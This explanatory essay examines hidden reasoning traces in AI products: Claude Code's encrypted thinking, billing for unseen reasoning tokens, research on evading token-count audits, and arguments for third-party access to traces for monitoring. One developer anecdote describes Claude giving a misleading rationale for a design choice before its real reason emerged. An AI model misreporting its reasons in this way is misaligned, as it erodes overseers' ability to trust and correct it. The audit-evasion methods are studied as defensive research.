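McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (June 2026) describes opening the logs that Claude Code saves on the user's computer. McCanna expected to find Claude's reasoning there but found a 600-character signature and no text. McCanna learned from Anthropic's documentation that the signature was the encrypted reasoning and that any reasoning text on the screen was a summary. McCanna warned readers to consider this before promising anyone an audit trail.

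Anthropic had disclosed this. Cherny had said in April that saved transcripts wouldn't contain the raw reasoning. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* also pointed out that the passage McCanna called "awfully indirect" had the heading "Summarized thinking". But a user who has only seen the product, where the text appears as "extended thinking", could reasonably mistake the summary for the original reasoning. Anthropic's current guide is harder to misread, since it says that what developers see is "never the raw chain of thought".

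McCanna's practical point is that the logs record what an agent did, but the user can't read what the agent wrote while deciding to do it. This holds whether or not Anthropic disclosed the practice.

A developer in the same discussion described how Claude Opus 4.8 had put a new feature in a separate, needlessly complicated module. When the team asked why, it said this would let them deploy the module as an independent service, which nobody had wanted. The real reason seemed to come out only after many more requests. A line recently added to the project's instructions had led Claude to believe it was forbidden to extend the original module. The developer thought the team would have caught this immediately if they could have inspected Claude's reasoning. They might also have caught it from a good summary, but not from an empty block.

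### Paying for hidden tokens

One of the first people to reply in the Gemini thread objected that customers could no longer verify the number of tokens on their bill.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic (2026). Suppose that one request produces a trace of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500. Leaving out the input, the customer pays:

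| Part of the output | Tokens | Cost | Can the customer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 10,000 | $0.40 | No |
| Final answer | 500 | $0.02 | Yes |
| Total | 10,500 | $0.42 | |

The customer pays the same whether they get a 2,000-token summary or an empty block. A company that sends 1,000 such requests a day pays $420, including $400 for text it can't read. If the provider's count of reasoning tokens were 10% too high, the company would pay an extra $40 a day, or $14,600 a year, and would have no obvious way to notice.

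The ratio in this example is realistic. *CoIn* (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. Providers disclose the charge, so customers agree to pay for reasoning they can't see, but they have to trust the provider's count of the reasoning tokens.

In the Claude Code dispute, benvanik asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens, and Anthropic's API now does. Customers can use the number to notice when a model starts to reason less, but they can't use it to confirm their bill, because Anthropic supplies both. The size of the encrypted block is a useful second measure, but it also comes from Anthropic.

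#### What an audit can verify

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term *token inflation* for adding hidden tokens to charge more without necessarily improving the answer. It proposes that auditors check, without seeing the full trace, whether the reported number of tokens is reasonable and whether the tokens contributed to the answer.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such audits by simulating a dishonest provider. They didn't investigate whether any real provider overcharges.

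In the audit that *CoIn* proposes, the provider cuts the trace into blocks of 256 tokens and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint that commits the provider to those blocks. The auditor then samples some blocks and scores how well their meaning fits the answer. Hoque and colleagues passed the audit by submitting the honest trace many times, since a repeated block fits the answer as well as the original. This inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, enough to turn a $100 bill for reasoning into $1,569. When a rule barred exact duplicates, they added a few tokens to each copy and still inflated the count by 687%.

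*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a model that estimates the length of the hidden reasoning trace from the question and answer, and flags bills that are far from the estimate. The same question and answer can come with a short or a long trace, so the auditor has to allow a wide margin. The provider can also inflate the estimate, because it controls the answer and supplies training data for the auditor. Hoque and colleagues raised the estimate by 30% by rewriting answers at greater length without changing their meaning, and by 247% by tampering with the training data.

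The third audit assumes that the customer can read the trace. Even then the count is uncertain, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. The auditor makes its own estimate for each request and looks for evidence of overcharging across all of them. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and took 41 off each of the others. Over ten requests, the provider gained

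10,000 − 9 × 41 = 9,631 tokens.

This raised the total by 50.85% over 1,000 requests, and the audit never noticed.

That result understates how useful readable traces are. If 9,631 tokens are 50.85% of the honest total for ten requests, an honest trace averages about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 7,600 characters of English. The inflated bill would be for nearly 12,000 tokens, which is more than one token per character. A customer could catch this by checking a single request if the interface returned the trace's text, but not if it returned an empty block.

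Present audits can therefore make overcharging harder but can't confirm that a bill is right. For example, choosing the scoring model only after the provider had committed to its blocks cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed the audit from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could count the tokens and sign a receipt. When reasoning is hidden, a provider could still feed padding to the hardware, so the hardware or a cryptographic proof would have to show that the model generated the counted tokens. They discuss these systems but don't build one, and the cost of running them at scale is unknown.

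Even a perfect token count would not reveal repetitive reasoning. If a model repeats itself for 8,000 tokens, the bill is correct because the model generated them, but the customer may have paid for nothing useful. Only someone who can read the trace, or a summary that mentions the repetition, would find out.

### The case for wider access

By August 2026, some developers had become resigned to hidden traces. Ronacher wrote in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that developers had lamented the practice "but mostly have to accept it". They can switch to a model with published weights, as several of the Gemini protesters threatened to do. Otherwise, they can see only as much of the reasoning as providers agree to show.

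#### Debugging

Subbarao Kambhampati, who coauthored two of the experiments on how people read reasoning text, doubts that raw traces help most users. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He also doubts that such text reliably shows how the model reached its answer.

Debugging doesn't always require a reliable explanation, though. If a trace shows the model assuming that all prices are in dollars, the developer learns that the prompt didn't name a currency, even if that reasoning didn't produce the answer. One user who replied to bcherny often discovered missing instructions this way. Another ran unattended agents and used a program to search their reasoning for warning signs. Whenever Claude called a fix "pragmatic", the program interrupted and told it to do the correct fix instead. This method could interrupt good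 work, since a third user had seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing anyway.

Google responded to such needs by promising better summaries. Anthropic offered the traces themselves to a few customers through its sales team, and Amazon's version of Anthropic's documentation referred customers to their account team. In June 2026, McCanna reported that full output required an enterprise agreement. A contract can forbid a customer to train models on the traces, which partly addresses the concern about distillation. But such agreements suit large companies better than the individual developers who wrote most of the complaints.

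#### Accountability

When an agent deletes the wrong files or rejects the wrong applicant, the people affected may want to see the reasoning it wrote before acting. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that hiding this reasoning is therefore more than a technical choice, because it determines whether outside auditors and the people who depend on a system can interpret it.

Anthropic's own research found that traces often omit what influenced the answer, but an investigator can use an incomplete record, and traces reveal much more than answers do. In the discussion under Cherny's post, a user asked why companies were afraid of anyone copying traces if they were incomplete. A reply said that a trace can improve a model's performance without accurately describing how the model works. That is correct, so a company can consistently claim both that traces are incomplete and that copying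 them is a threat.

Encryption offers a compromise. After an accident, the provider could decrypt the customer's saved blocks for an investigator without showing raw traces to customers in general. This would work only if the customer had kept the blocks and the provider had kept the key.

#### Oversight from outside the laboratories

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the leading developers should help third parties get access to traces. It also recommends that they publish four measures: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehavior from them, and how much better monitoring works with the traces than without them. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four, but each measure had been reported by at least one leading developer, so cost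 or difficulty is a weak excuse for leaving one out.

OpenAI has not opened its reasoning traces, but it has added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has also published code and data that let others run many of the tests on models whose traces they can read. For OpenAI's own hidden traces, outsiders still have to rely on the results that OpenAI reports.

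Access under an agreement has limits too. *total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gathered information from AI companies for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies could redact whatever they chose, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When METR was able to talk to more people, those people raised considerations that the small group had missed. Researchers who read hidden traces under similar terms could have the same difficulty.

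A provider could also make the reasoning traces of its older models readable. Rivals would gain less from copying a model the provider has already surpassed, and researchers could compare thousands of real traces with their summaries. Anthropic did something close to this when it left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces readable after releasing Claude 4. The provider would have to generate new traces rather than publish its old decryption keys, because the encrypted blocks in shared transcripts can contain customers' passwords. Developers debugging a current model would gain little, and results from an old model might not apply to its successors.
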